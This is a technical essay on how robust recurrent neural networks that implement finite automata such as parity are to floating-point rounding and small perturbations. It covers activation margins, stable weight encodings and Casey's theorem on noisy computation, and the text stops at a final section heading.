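# Robustness of discrete algorithms learned by recurrent neural networks to small numerical perturbations

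## Recurrent networks, finite automata and floating-point numbers

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input symbol. *Finite-state computation in analog neural networks* (Forcada and Carrasco, 2001) explains that the networks of on-or-off neurons McCulloch and Pitts described in the 1940s are finite automata. Later networks have real-valued units because training by gradient descent needs smooth functions. These networks can still learn tasks that a small automaton solves. The robustness question is whether small numerical changes, such as rounding errors or added noise, disturb what they have learned.

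The usual small example is parity, the task of reading a string of zeros and ones and reporting after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. An automaton with two states can do this by switching state on a 1 and keeping the same state on a 0. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all strings up to length 10. The error also fell to about zero on much longer strings, tested up to length 10,000. The network multiplies a vector of 100 numbers by a matrix, adds a term for the input and sets negative results to zero, but none of its components is marked "even" or "odd".

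We can therefore describe the network either by its matrix arithmetic, which predicts every output, including mistakes, or by the two-state automaton, which is far shorter and predicts correct answers at any length. If the automaton explains the behaviour, small changes in the numbers should make no difference. If the behaviour instead depends on the exact values, the automaton only summarises the test results, and a change in the eighth decimal place might cause errors. Accuracy at length 10,000 is some evidence for the automaton, since a computer rounds its results at every update, but those runs test only the rounding errors that occurred in them.

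Forcada and Carrasco describe a common failure they call instability, in which a trained network follows a finite automaton on short strings but departs from it on longer ones. They add that an automaton extracted from a network often handles long strings better than the network does. In such cases, the automaton describes fairly well what the network approximates but predicts the network's behavior on long strings poorly.

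### The update and the automaton

A simple recurrent network computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after symbol $t$, and $x_t$ is a vector that encodes the symbol, usually with a 1 in the symbol's own position and 0 elsewhere. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$. The weighted sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The tanh function maps each pre-activation to a value between −1 and 1. When a pre-activation is far from zero, the tanh curve is almost flat and the unit is saturated. A separate output layer turns the hidden state into an answer. Many networks, including van Rossem and Saxe's, use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, instead of tanh.

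A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$, an initial state and a set of accepting states. For parity, $Q$ is {even, odd}, the initial state is even and the accepting state is odd. The transition function takes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the old state and the new symbol.

A single layer of units cannot compute XOR, so it is not obvious that a simple recurrent network can do parity at all. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) give a way round this that works for any finite automaton. The network has one unit for each pair of a previous state and a current symbol, which makes four units for parity. Two of the pairs, (even, 0) and (odd, 1), lead to the even state, and the other two lead to the odd state. At each step the network adds up the units that lead to each state.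 The unit for state $q$ and symbol $a$ then computes

$$\max(0,\; N_q + [x_t = a] - 1),$$

where $N_q$ is the total for state $q$ and the square bracket equals 1 if the current symbol is $a$ and 0 otherwise. Exactly one unit equals 1 and the rest equal 0. On the input 110 the active unit is (even, 1), then (odd, 1), then (even, 0), and the last of these leads to even, the right answer.

### From a hidden state to a discrete one

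Saying that a network "is in the odd state" requires a decoding map, which assigns each hidden state to a state of the automaton. In the four-unit network, the map can assign each hidden vector to the automaton state with the larger total. Two different hidden vectors then decode to "even", which is harmless because a decoding map need not be one-to-one.

Trained networks have no such layout, and researchers mostly use one of two rules to assign hidden vectors to states. The simpler rule takes the sign of every unit, which turns a vector of $d$ numbers into a string of $d$ pluses and minuses, and then assigns each string to a state. Signs suit tanh units well because, according to *The Sign Code* (2026), units on the positive and negative sides of a trained tanh network contribute with comparable magnitude, so neither side counts as "off". The other rule is to run the network on many strings,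 group the hidden vectors into clusters and assign any new vector to the nearest cluster centre. This works best where the clusters are tight. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found that longer training draws the vectors for one automaton state towards a single point.

### Floating-point numbers

A computer stores each entry of the hidden state as a floating-point number, which has a sign, a significand (the digits, also called the mantissa) and an exponent that places the binary point. For example, 0.9 is stored as roughly +1.8 × 2⁻¹. Flipping the last binary digit of the significand changes the number very slightly, whereas flipping the sign negates it and flipping a high digit of the exponent can multiply it by an enormous factor. The small perturbations discussed here are changes to the low digits of the significand.

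The unit roundoff $u$ of a floating-point format is the largest relative error from rounding a real number within range to the nearest number in the format. For a significand of $t$ binary digits, it equals $2^{-t}$. Under the IEEE standard, each basic operation returns the exact result multiplied by $1 + \delta$, with $|\delta| \le u$ (Higham, *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic*, 2020). The table gives the three formats that matter most for neural networks, with bit counts and roundoffs from Higham's *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 Versus bfloat16* (2018). The last column is a direct calculation.

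| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | Stored value of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | 0.89999998 |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 0.89990234 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | 0.8984375 |

The significand counts include an implicit leading digit that is not stored. Bfloat16 has the same exponent range as float32 but only about three decimal digits of precision, compared with about eight for float32. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) quotes the reason for this design, which is that neural networks are much more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa. A tanh unit stays between −1 and 1, so storing it in bfloat16 changes its value by at most about 0.002.

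### Why every digital network is a finite automaton, and why that settles little

Because a floating-point format contains finitely many numbers, a network that runs on a computer has finitely many possible hidden states. If the computer always does the arithmetic in the same order, the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the input symbol, so the network is a finite automaton. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, state that a network with $D$ units and $k$ bits per number corresponds to an automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved that simple recurrent networks of finite precision can recognise exactly the languages that finite automata can.

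According to other theorems, recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the conflict to different assumptions about arithmetic. The Turing-completeness proofs assume exact real or rational numbers, while the automaton results assume a finite set of values.

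None of this shows whether a network has learned parity robustly. A network that tracks parity perfectly is a finite automaton, but so is one that fails on the eleventh symbol or one with random weights. With $d$ float32 numbers, the automaton has up to $2^{32d}$ states, which is $2^{3200}$ for 100 units. Changing the last digit of one unit's value moves the network from one of these states to another, and the theorem does not determine whether the two states lead to the same answers later.

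Finding a small automaton inside the large one would be informative. For parity, the states that matter among the $2^{3200}$ would have to form two groups, with every 1 switching the network to the other group and every 0 keeping it in its current group. Nearby vectors would also have to belong to the same group.

### Three grades of agreement

Let $F_a$ be the network's update on symbol $a$, $T_a$ the automaton's transition on $a$, and $d$ the decoding map.

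**Agreement on visited states.** Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, say that a network tracks an automaton if $d(h_0)$ is the automaton's initial state and

$$d(F_a(h)) = T_a(d(h))$$

for every symbol $a$ and every hidden state $h$ that the network can reach from its start. The decoded state is then right after every string, of whatever length. But the definition places no condition on any other vector, however close it lies to a reachable one.

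Siems and colleagues give an example of a construction that is correct in exact arithmetic but of little use in practice. The hidden state has one coordinate per automaton state. After $t$ symbols, the coordinate of the current state holds $2^{-t}$ and the others hold 0, so in exact arithmetic the position of the nonzero entry always identifies the current state. For parity, the vectors for "even" and "odd" are only about a millionth apart after 20 symbols. The smallest positive float32 number is $2^{-149}$, so the nonzero entry rounds to zero by step 150 at the latest, and the parity is lost.

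**Agreement for one step nearby** requires the equation to hold also from vectors that the network does not normally reach. For every $h'$ within distance $e$ of a reachable $h$, and for every symbol $a$, $d(F_a(h'))$ must equal $T_a(d(h))$. The shrinking code fails this test for every fixed $e$, because eventually some vector lies within $e$ of both an "even" vector and an "odd" one.

Lasting agreement nearby requires the decoded state to be correct after every further string of symbols, starting from any point in the same neighbourhood. Only this condition makes the network's logic independent of numerical detail smaller than $e$.

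In the four-unit parity network, a correct next step does not guarantee lasting agreement. The network is always right with exact values, and its next step decodes correctly from anywhere within 0.1 of a visited state. But if the active unit starts at 1.001 instead of 1, the correct unit computes 1.001 + 1 − 1 = 1.001 at the next symbol, so the error persists. The unit for the right state and the wrong symbol, which leads to the wrong state, computes 1.001 + 0 − 1 = 0.001 instead of 0. Each further symbol adds another 0.001 to the total for the wrong state. After about 1,000 symbols, the totals for the right and wrong states are equal, and the network can no longer determine the parity. A smaller initial error only delays the failure, so lasting agreement does not hold for any positive $e$. This calculation uses a hand-built network, and a trained one may behave quite differently. Still,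 it supports the argument in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) that robust tracking requires controlling accumulated errors as well as representing the right transitions.

The construction also works with units that clip their values at 1 as well as at 0. With clipping at both ends, the raised unit returns to 1 after one step. The wrong total keeps the 0.001 it has already received but gains nothing more, so the decoded state stays correct indefinitely. But if the active unit receives a new error of 0.001 at every step, the wrong total grows as before.

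Rounding can introduce an error at every step, so a useful guarantee has to cover repeated errors. Conditions that Casey published in 1996, which Forcada and Carrasco restate, provide the basis for one. Each automaton state has its own region of hidden-state space, and the regions do not overlap. The network starts in the region of the initial state. On each symbol, the update maps the whole of the current region into the region that the automaton's rule prescribes, and the network's output matches the automaton's. A network that meets these conditions always follows the automaton's transitions. If the update also lands at least a distance $r$ inside the next region's boundary, the state stays in the correct region even with a new error smaller than $r$ at every step. Contraction, the shrinking of a perturbation as the network updates, creates this margin. Saturated tanh units can shrink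 perturbations because their slope is almost zero.

### What changes in a perturbation

A perturbation of the hidden state adds a small vector to $h_t$ at one or more steps. Recurrent networks are more vulnerable to this than feedforward networks because they apply the same weights to the perturbation at every step and may amplify it, as *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) points out.

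Perturbing the weights changes the network's update rule in the same way at every step of the sequence. Converting a float32 network to bfloat16, for example, changes each weight by up to about 0.4%. The altered network visits different hidden states, so a decoding map that fits the original network may need to be checked on the altered one. Whether a weight change of this size can switch a unit depends on the margin, the smallest distance between the unit's pre-activation and its switching threshold over the states and inputs considered.

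Perturbations of the arithmetic change how the computer evaluates the update, but not the weights. Siems and colleagues describe a simple model that rounds once per update, and note that real implementations may round several times. The order of operations also matters. In an example from Nowak and colleagues, float32 arithmetic gives $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} = 0$, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, whereas $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24}) = 1$. Two machines with the same weights and input can therefore compute different hidden states. The size of the difference is often hard to predict because, according to the survey *Floating-point arithmetic*, manufacturers frequently do not document the arithmetic of their machine-learning hardware clearly. An analysis can treat all such errors as a small vector added to the hidden state at each step, and can then apply the region condition if a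 bound on their size is available.

For parity and similar tasks, the input symbols are exact, and robustness concerns the numbers that the network computes from them. Changing a 1 to a 0 changes the correct parity, so a network that kept its old answer would be wrong. Work on networks for control, where inputs are continuous measurements, often requires stability to changes in both the internal state and the inputs, but defines the two separately. *R2DN* (2025) uses contraction for the internal state and a bound on how strongly outputs respond to inputs.

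## Activation margins and networks built to be stable

When a network's units are saturated, we can calculate from its weights whether Casey's region conditions hold and how much error the regions absorb.

### A bound on the absorbed error

In a network of tanh units, each automaton state can correspond to one or more corners, meaning vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. The margin $m$ of such a network is the smallest absolute value of any unit's pre-activation when the hidden state is exactly at a corner, taken over all symbols and all corners that the network should visit.

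A tanh unit never quite reaches +1 or −1, so the real hidden state is only close to a corner. If each entry is off by at most $e$, the pre-activation of unit $i$ moves by at most

$$e\sum_j |W_{ij}|.$$

Let $R$ be the largest of these sums over all units. If $eR < m$, no pre-activation crosses zero, so every unit takes the correct sign. $R$ includes only the recurrent weights because the input symbols are exact.

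Each pre-activation is then still at least $m - eR$ away from zero, and the unit's output lies within $1-\tanh(m-eR)$ of the correct value. Rounding the output adds a further error of at most $\rho$. So if

$$1-\tanh(m-eR)+\rho \le e,$$

the new hidden state is again within $e$ of the correct corner. The same calculation applies to the next symbol and the one after that, so the bound holds for strings of any length. To allow for rounding inside the weighted sum as well, we can subtract that error from $m$.

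The term $1-\tanh(m)$ falls quickly as the margin grows, from 0.036 for a margin of 2 to 0.0007 for 4 and about 0.00001 for 6. For units that use the logistic function $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the corners have entries 0 and 1, and $s(-(m-eR))$ replaces the tanh term. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) relies on a similar fact. If the pre-activations of a logistic network always stay more than some fixed distance from zero, the network is equivalent to one with on-or-off units, and the number of bits it needs does not grow with the length of the string.

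### A one-unit memory

The smallest example is a single unit that stores a sign and has no input:

$$h' = \tanh(4h).$$

A positive starting value settles at about 0.9993 and a negative one at about −0.9993. The slope of the update at these values is about 0.005, so each step shrinks a small error nearly 200-fold. If a perturbation lowers the positive value by 0.1, the error falls to about 0.0008 after one step and to less than 0.00001 after two.

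We can also calculate the effect of changing the last binary digit of $h$. Float32 numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Moving $h$ by that amount changes the next value by about 0.0000000003, far less than the gap between neighbouring numbers, so rounding will usually remove the difference. We have not measured this on a trained network.

An error that recurs at every step is harder to withstand than a single error. The unit stays positive if, for some positive $h$, $\tanh(4h)$ exceeds $h$ by at least the size of the error added at each step, because a state that starts at or above $h$ then never falls below it. The largest such excess is 0.54, far above the 0.002 that bfloat16 rounding can introduce.

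The sign also survives with any other weight above 1, but with much less room. The table gives the same calculation for four weights.

| Recurrent weight | Stable values | Slope there | Largest error absorbed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.9993 | 0.005 | 0.54 |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 1.05 | ±0.371 | 0.91 | 0.007 |
| 1.01 | ±0.172 | 0.98 | 0.0007 |

With a weight of 1.05, an error takes about 70 steps to shrink a thousandfold. With a weight of 1.01, the stored value is near 0.17, where bfloat16 rounding can introduce an error of up to 0.0005, close to the largest the memory can tolerate. At a weight of 1 or less, the only stable value is zero, so the memory fades.

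In a network with many units, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes take the place of the single slope. Near a fixed point, eigenvalues smaller than 1 in absolute value shrink small errors, and larger ones expand them. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, applies this to loops, where an automaton stays in the same state on some symbol. In the paper's experiments, each loop corresponded to a stable hidden state to which the network returned when it read that symbol repeatedly.

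### A two-unit parity network

A memory only has to keep its state, whereas parity also requires switching. Two logistic units are enough for it:

$$h_1' = s(H(h_1-h_2+x-0.5)),$$
$$h_2' = s(H(h_1-h_2+x-1.5)).$$

Here $x$ is the input symbol, 0 or 1, and $H$ is the gain, a positive number that multiplies all the weights. The difference $h_1-h_2$ stores the parity, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. The first unit turns on if the old parity or the symbol is 1, and the second turns on only if both are, so their difference is the XOR of the old parity and the symbol.

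| Old parity | Symbol | Pre-activation of unit 1 | Pre-activation of unit 2 | New $(h_1,h_2)$ | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | −0.5H | −1.5H | (0, 0) | even |
| even | 1 | 0.5H | −0.5H | (1, 0) | odd |
| odd | 0 | 0.5H | −0.5H | (1, 0) | odd |
| odd | 1 | 1.5H | 0.5H | (1, 1) | even |

If we replace the logistic function with a step from 0 to 1, this truth table is the same for every positive $H$, and the network computes parity perfectly. With the logistic function, the result depends on $H$.

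Both updates use the old hidden state only through $d = h_1-h_2$, so we can follow that one number:

$$d' = f(d+x), \qquad f(y)=s(H(y-0.5))-s(H(y-1.5)).$$

The function $f$ is symmetric about its single peak at $y=1$. For $H=10$, $f(0.2)$ is 0.047 and $f(0.8)$ is 0.952. So whenever $d$ is within 0.2 of the correct parity, the next $d$ is within 0.05 of the correct next parity, whichever symbol the network reads. The network therefore tolerates a new error of up to 0.15 in $d$ at every step, or 0.075 in each unit, on strings of any length.

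The general bound, with $m=5$ and $R=20$, guarantees only 0.053 per unit. It assumes that both units can be as close as possible to their thresholds at the same time, but in this network, when the result is odd, a change in $d$ that moves one unit closer to its threshold moves the other away.

For $H=4$, we can start from a perfect "odd" state and feed the network zeros, which should leave the parity unchanged.

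| Zeros read | $d$ for $H=10$ | $d$ for $H=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.644 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.579 |
| 8 | 0.986 | 0.511 |
| 9 | 0.986 | 0.493 |

With the threshold for "odd" at 0.5, the network with $H=4$ gives the wrong answer after nine zeros, and the value keeps falling towards 0.311. If the network starts in the "even" state and reads zeros, the value rises to the same 0.311, so the hidden state eventually no longer distinguishes the two parities. This failure occurs even in exact arithmetic, without any rounding. The two networks have the same truth table, so the logic alone does not make a network stable. For this design, a run of zeros preserves "odd" only if $H$ exceeds about 4.7.

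Tiňo and colleagues describe a similar decay in trained networks that are unstable on long strings. A region of hidden-state space at first acts as an automaton state with a loop, but gradually stops doing so as the network repeatedly reads the loop's symbol.

### Encoding any automaton

In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles showed how to build a stable network for any finite automaton. Their network is second-order, meaning each recurrent weight multiplies the product of a state unit and an input unit. In effect, each input symbol selects its own matrix of recurrent weights.

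The network has one logistic unit for each automaton state. The unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the others close to 0. Suppose symbol $a$ takes the automaton from state $q$ to state $r$. For that symbol, the weight from $q$'s unit to $r$'s unit is $+H$. If $r$ differs from $q$, the weight from $q$'s unit to itself is $-H$, which helps switch $q$'s unit off. The other weights between state units are zero, and every unit has a bias of $-H/2$.

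On a transition from $q$ to a different state $r$, the unit for $r$ therefore receives about $H - H/2 = H/2$ and turns on, while the unit for $q$ receives about $-H - H/2 = -3H/2$ and turns off. One more unit indicates whether the automaton accepts the string, with a weight of $+H$ for each transition into an accepting state and $-H$ for every other transition. Encoding an automaton with $n$ states and $k$ symbols takes $n+1$ units and at most $3nk$ weights.

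For parity, this encoding contains the one-unit memory from above. When the symbol is 0, each state unit is connected only to itself and follows

$$x' = s(H(x-\tfrac12)).$$

Substituting $u = 2x-1$ turns this into $u' = \tanh(Hu/4)$, a tanh memory with weight $H/4$, so a gain of $H=4$ corresponds to a weight of 1. The unit always drifts to 0.5 when $H$ is below 4, but above 4 it has a low and a high stable value, which add up to 1. Convergence to these values is very slow when $H$ is just above 4. An earlier version of the proof by Omlin and Giles covers the same threshold.

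Larger automata need a larger $H$ because the "off" units are not exactly zero. With $H=6$, for instance, a unit that receives only its bias has the value 0.047. Suppose that $D$ different states lead to state $r$ on the same symbol and that none of them is the current state. The unit for $r$ should stay off, but it receives $D$ small signals at once. In the worst case, all of them are equally large, and the low values follow

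$$x' = s(H(Dx-\tfrac12)).$$

If $H$ is too small for the given $D$, this recurrence has no stable low value, so the small signals reinforce one another until units that should be off turn on. A second recurrence describes the unit that should turn on, in the worst case where it receives only one high signal and its own leftover low value reduces that signal through the $-H$ connection.

Omlin and Giles prove that the low signals stay low and the high signals stay high indefinitely if $H$ is large enough for both recurrences to have separate low and high stable values, and if these values satisfy certain inequalities. With a further condition on the output unit, the network accepts exactly the same strings as the automaton, whatever their length. The theorem applies to exact arithmetic and shows only that suitable weights exist. Omlin and Giles do not claim that training finds them, although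 *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular* (2020) reports discrete states in networks trained with noise.

### The same result from intervals

Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, reach guarantees of this kind with a simpler argument, close to the margin bound. They divide each unit's range into a low interval from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, a high interval from $\varepsilon_1$ to 1 and a forbidden interval between them. Digital electronics uses the same method to get reliable on-or-off behaviour from analog circuits. The task is then to choose weights that keep every unit out of the forbidden interval.

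In their main second-order encoding, the weight is $H$ for each transition of the automaton and zero everywhere else, and the bias is again $-H/2$. Two inequalities are enough for logistic units:

$$s(H(\varepsilon_1-\tfrac12)) \ge \varepsilon_1, \qquad s(H(\chi\varepsilon_0-\tfrac12)) \le \varepsilon_0.$$

The left-hand inequality covers a unit that should turn on and receives at least one high signal, which in the worst case is only $\varepsilon_1$. The second inequality covers a unit that should stay off and receives up to $\chi$ low signals, each as large as $\varepsilon_0$. The fan-in $\chi$ is the largest number of states that lead to the same next state, or to the same output, on one symbol. The second inequality has the same form as Omlin and Giles's recurrence for low signals.

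Carrasco and colleagues calculated the smallest $H$ that satisfies both conditions.

| Fan-in $\chi$ | Smallest $H$ | Top of low interval $\varepsilon_0$ | Bottom of high interval $\varepsilon_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just above 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.18 | 0.075 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 0.042 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 0.028 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 11.47 | 0.009 | 0.997 |

The required gain depends on the fan-in, not directly on the number of states or symbols, and grows more slowly than the logarithm of the fan-in. The second-order network needs one state unit per automaton state.

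Carrasco and colleagues extend the method to ordinary first-order networks, which add the contributions of the hidden state and the input instead of multiplying them. These networks need one state unit for each state-symbol pair. Each of these units needs a bias of $-3H/2$ so that it turns on only when it receives both a state signal and an input signal. The conditions on $H$ stay the same.

For parity, this first-order network has four state units, as does the ReLU network in the previous section. In the ReLU network, a single small error eventually destroyed the result. Here the fan-in is 2, so with logistic units and $H$ above 7.18, each update pushes low values back down and high values back up.

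At the smallest permitted gain $H$, the guarantee tolerates no rounding error, because the low-signal inequality holds only as an equality. A slightly larger $H$ allows some error. For a fan-in of 2, the same inequalities allow a new rounding error of up to 0.018 in every unit at every step when $H=8$, and up to 0.053 when $H=10$. Rounding a unit's output to bfloat16 produces an error well below both limits. Carrasco and colleagues treat the case without noise but note that their results extend easily to bounded noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it will occasionally exceed any such limit.

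### What the numerical tests found

Both groups tested their networks to find out how large $H$ must be in practice. Omlin and Giles encoded a random automaton with 100 states and ran the network on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each, raising $H$ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. Performance improved steeply between 5 and 6, and the network made no errors above 6.3.

Omlin and Giles, in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the test with automata of 10, 100 and 1,000 states. The networks classified all the strings of length 1,000 correctly once $H$ exceeded 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 respectively. The value from the worst-case analysis was 13.8 for the 100-state automaton. The $H$ needed in these tests barely changed as the number of states grew a hundredfold, although the paper also describes extreme automata for which $H$ must grow with size.

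Carrasco and colleagues searched for the smallest $H$ that worked on small random machines, using every binary string up to length 20. The required $H$ rose with string length and then levelled off. When outputs only had to be on the correct side of 0.5, the biased and first-order encodings needed on average about half of the theoretical $H$. The average rose to more than 95% when outputs had to stay inside the calculated low and high intervals. Repeating the search with 200 random strings of length 2,000 changed the required $H$ by at most 0.02.

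They also varied the numerical precision directly, by limiting the number of significant digits the logistic function returned. This barely changed the required $H$, except in one case, which shows how a network can compute the right answer without being robust.

The exception was a second-order encoding that has no biases and uses weights of $+H$ and $-H$, applied to machines with two states. The theory asks for $H$ above 2, but in the tests almost any positive $H$ seemed to work, and the smallest working value kept falling as the precision increased. We can see why by calculating the difference $d$ between the two state units for parity. On a 0, it follows

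$$d' = s(Hd)-s(-Hd) = \tanh(Hd/2),$$

and on a 1 it also changes sign. If $H$ is below 2, the difference shrinks at every step but never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so its sign is always correct. With $H=1$ it roughly halves each time. After about 24 steps in float32, the two units are so close to 0.5 that they round to the same number, and the parity is gone. Above $H=2$, the difference settles at a nonzero value, and extra digits no longer matter.

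### Why the worst case can be too strict

The theoretical $H$ is sufficient but often larger than necessary. The proof assumes that all the low signals reaching the unit with the largest fan-in are at their maximum at the same time. In an actual run, many are much smaller. A unit that receives no transition on the current symbol gets only its negative bias, which pushes its value down to $s(-H/2)$, below the worst-case level. Omlin and Giles describe this as a built-in reset, and it keeps most units well away from the limit.

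The proof also covers every point in each region, while a network that starts from a fixed initial state visits only some of them. Carrasco and colleagues point out that there may be no input string that leads to the worst points. If so, a smaller $H$ can work even though it does not satisfy the inequalities.

This does not justify using half the theoretical value for every automaton. Under the stricter standard, some of the random machines needed the full theoretical $H$. These machines have loops in which a state receives a signal only from itself, so the stable high value lies exactly at the edge of the forbidden interval, and any smaller $H$ moves it inside.

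### Larger weights and relative errors

Multiplying all the weights and biases of a network by 10 multiplies both $R$ and every margin at the corners by 10, so the condition $eR<m$ limits the state error to the same value as before. In the two-unit parity network, $m=0.5H$ and $R=2H$, so the limit is 0.25 for any $H$. A larger gain does not raise this limit, but it reduces the saturation error, which leaves more of the 0.25 for other errors.

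Relative errors in the weights behave similarly. The most sensitive case in the parity network is the second unit when the hidden state is (1, 1) and the symbol is 1. Its pre-activation is

$$H(1-1+1-1.5) = -0.5H.$$

The absolute values of the four terms add up to $4.5H$. If each weight and bias can be off by a fraction $\delta$, the sum can change by up to $4.5H\delta$, which is enough to cancel the margin of $0.5H$ when $\delta$ is one ninth, or about 11%. This limit is the same for $H=10$ and $H=1{,}000$. Converting the weights to bfloat16 changes this pre-activation by at most $0.018H$. That is small compared with the margin, but choosing a larger $H$ would increase both in proportion.

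Scaling does help against weight errors of a fixed absolute size. Omlin and Giles analysed networks in which the weights that would otherwise be zero take random values between $-W$ and $W$. They derived conditions under which the network still classifies strings of any length correctly, whatever the distribution of the random values. The largest permitted $W$ grows with $H$, because $H$ scales the programmed weights but not the random ones. It shrinks as the network gets larger, because more random weights interfere with each unit.

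Large weights also make any further training harder, because saturated units pass on very little gradient. Carrasco and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest $H$ that still gives a guarantee.

### Margins measured on test strings

To estimate a trained network's margin, one can run many test strings and record the smallest distance between any pre-activation and its threshold. This gives the margin only over the hidden states that those strings reached, and the margin could be smaller at other states.

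For example, if the two-unit parity network with $H=4.6$ starts from a perfect "odd" state and reads ten zeros, $d$ is still about 0.67, above 0.5. It then falls very slowly, by less than 0.003 per step in places, but it does not stop falling. After a little more than 50 zeros, $d$ drops below 0.5 and the network outputs "even".

A random binary string of 1,000 symbols has less than one chance in a trillion of containing 50 zeros in a row. Shorter runs cause little trouble, because the next visit to the "even" state corrects most of the error. The network would therefore almost certainly pass a test on thousands of random strings, with a clearly positive margin on all of them. It would still fail on a string of one 1 and 60 zeros.

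A guarantee has to cover all the states that any string can reach. For saturated networks, we can find the corners that represent these states. Starting from the initial corner, we apply every symbol to each corner found so far, replacing each unit's output with the sign of its pre-activation (or with 0 or 1 for logistic units), until no new corners appear. The resulting list is finite, though it may be very long for a network with 100 units. For the parity network it contains just (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the margin over these three corners is $0.5H$. The bound holds with room for rounding when $H=10$, but no value of $e$ satisfies it when $H=4.6$.

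## Theorems on what noisy recurrent networks can compute

The stable networks described so far keep each automaton state in its own region of hidden-state space and push the hidden state back into that region at every step. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that any recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation robustly must organise its hidden states in this way, so that they mimic the minimal automaton, the one with the fewest states that gives the right answers. The theorem covers both trained and hand-built networks.

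### What robust computation requires

In Casey's setting, the network accepts a string if the final hidden state lies in an accept region and rejects it if the state lies in a separate reject region. Noise may add any vector up to a fixed size $e$ to the hidden state after each update, and the network must still classify every string correctly. Tiňo and colleagues explain that this noise can represent the rounding errors of a digital computer.

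According to Carrasco and colleagues' summary of the result, the hidden states under these conditions must fall into disjoint closed sets, one for each automaton state. Each set must have a nonempty interior, meaning that it contains a small ball, so the network does not have to reach an exact value. The set for "odd", for example, can contain every hidden vector from which the network's outputs on all further strings match the automaton's outputs from "odd".

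The sets cannot overlap. For example, the parity is odd after the string 1 and even after 11. In each case, noise can move the hidden state to any point within $e$ of the update's result. If these two neighbourhoods shared a vector, the network could reach it after either string and would then give the same output for both, although the parities differ. The same reasoning applies to any two strings that the automaton must distinguish.

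It also limits how many states can fit. Suppose that each of $n$ units lies between −1 and 1 and that noise can move each unit by up to $e$. Each neighbourhood is then a cube with sides of length $2e$, and at most

$$(1+1/e)^n$$

such cubes fit without overlapping. With two units and $e=0.1$, the network can distinguish at most 121 automaton states after reading at least one symbol.

A noisy network of finite size can therefore perform only finite-state computations. Casey stated this as a corollary in the 1996 paper, but the proof was technically incorrect because it used facts from the proof of the main theorem that were not in the theorem's narrower statement. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular* (Casey, 1998) restated the theorem in the generality needed and corrected the proof, so the corollary stands.

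### Attractors for loops and cycles

Casey also proved that some regions must contain an attractor, a set of hidden states that draws in all nearby ones. This holds when the automaton stays in a state whenever it reads a certain symbol, because the network must then keep its hidden state in the matching region however often that symbol repeats, despite new noise at every step.

For parity, the symbol 0 leaves both states unchanged, so the network needs two separate attractors for that symbol. The two-unit logistic network with $H=10$ has them, at $d \approx 0.007$ for "even" and $d \approx 0.986$ for "odd". With $H=4$ it has only one, at 0.311, so no decoding map can make that network robust. An affine recurrence also fails this requirement, because it has at most one attracting point for each symbol.

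When the input symbol is 1, the parity alternates, and the attractor is a set of points that the network visits in turn. Tiňo and colleagues found such attractors in trained networks. A two-state cycle in the automaton produced an attracting orbit of period two, and a five-state cycle produced one of period five in a network with three state units.

A network that is correct only in exact arithmetic may lack this structure. For any single test string, the hidden vectors that lead to the right output form an open set, so a small enough perturbation to any of them leaves the output correct. The vectors that work for every string form the intersection of infinitely many such sets, which need not be open. Tiňo and colleagues note that if it is not, an arbitrarily small perturbation may cause an error. The encoding whose stored difference halves at every step has two open regions, but it fails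 because its only attractor lies on the boundary between them.

### Random noise and occasional errors

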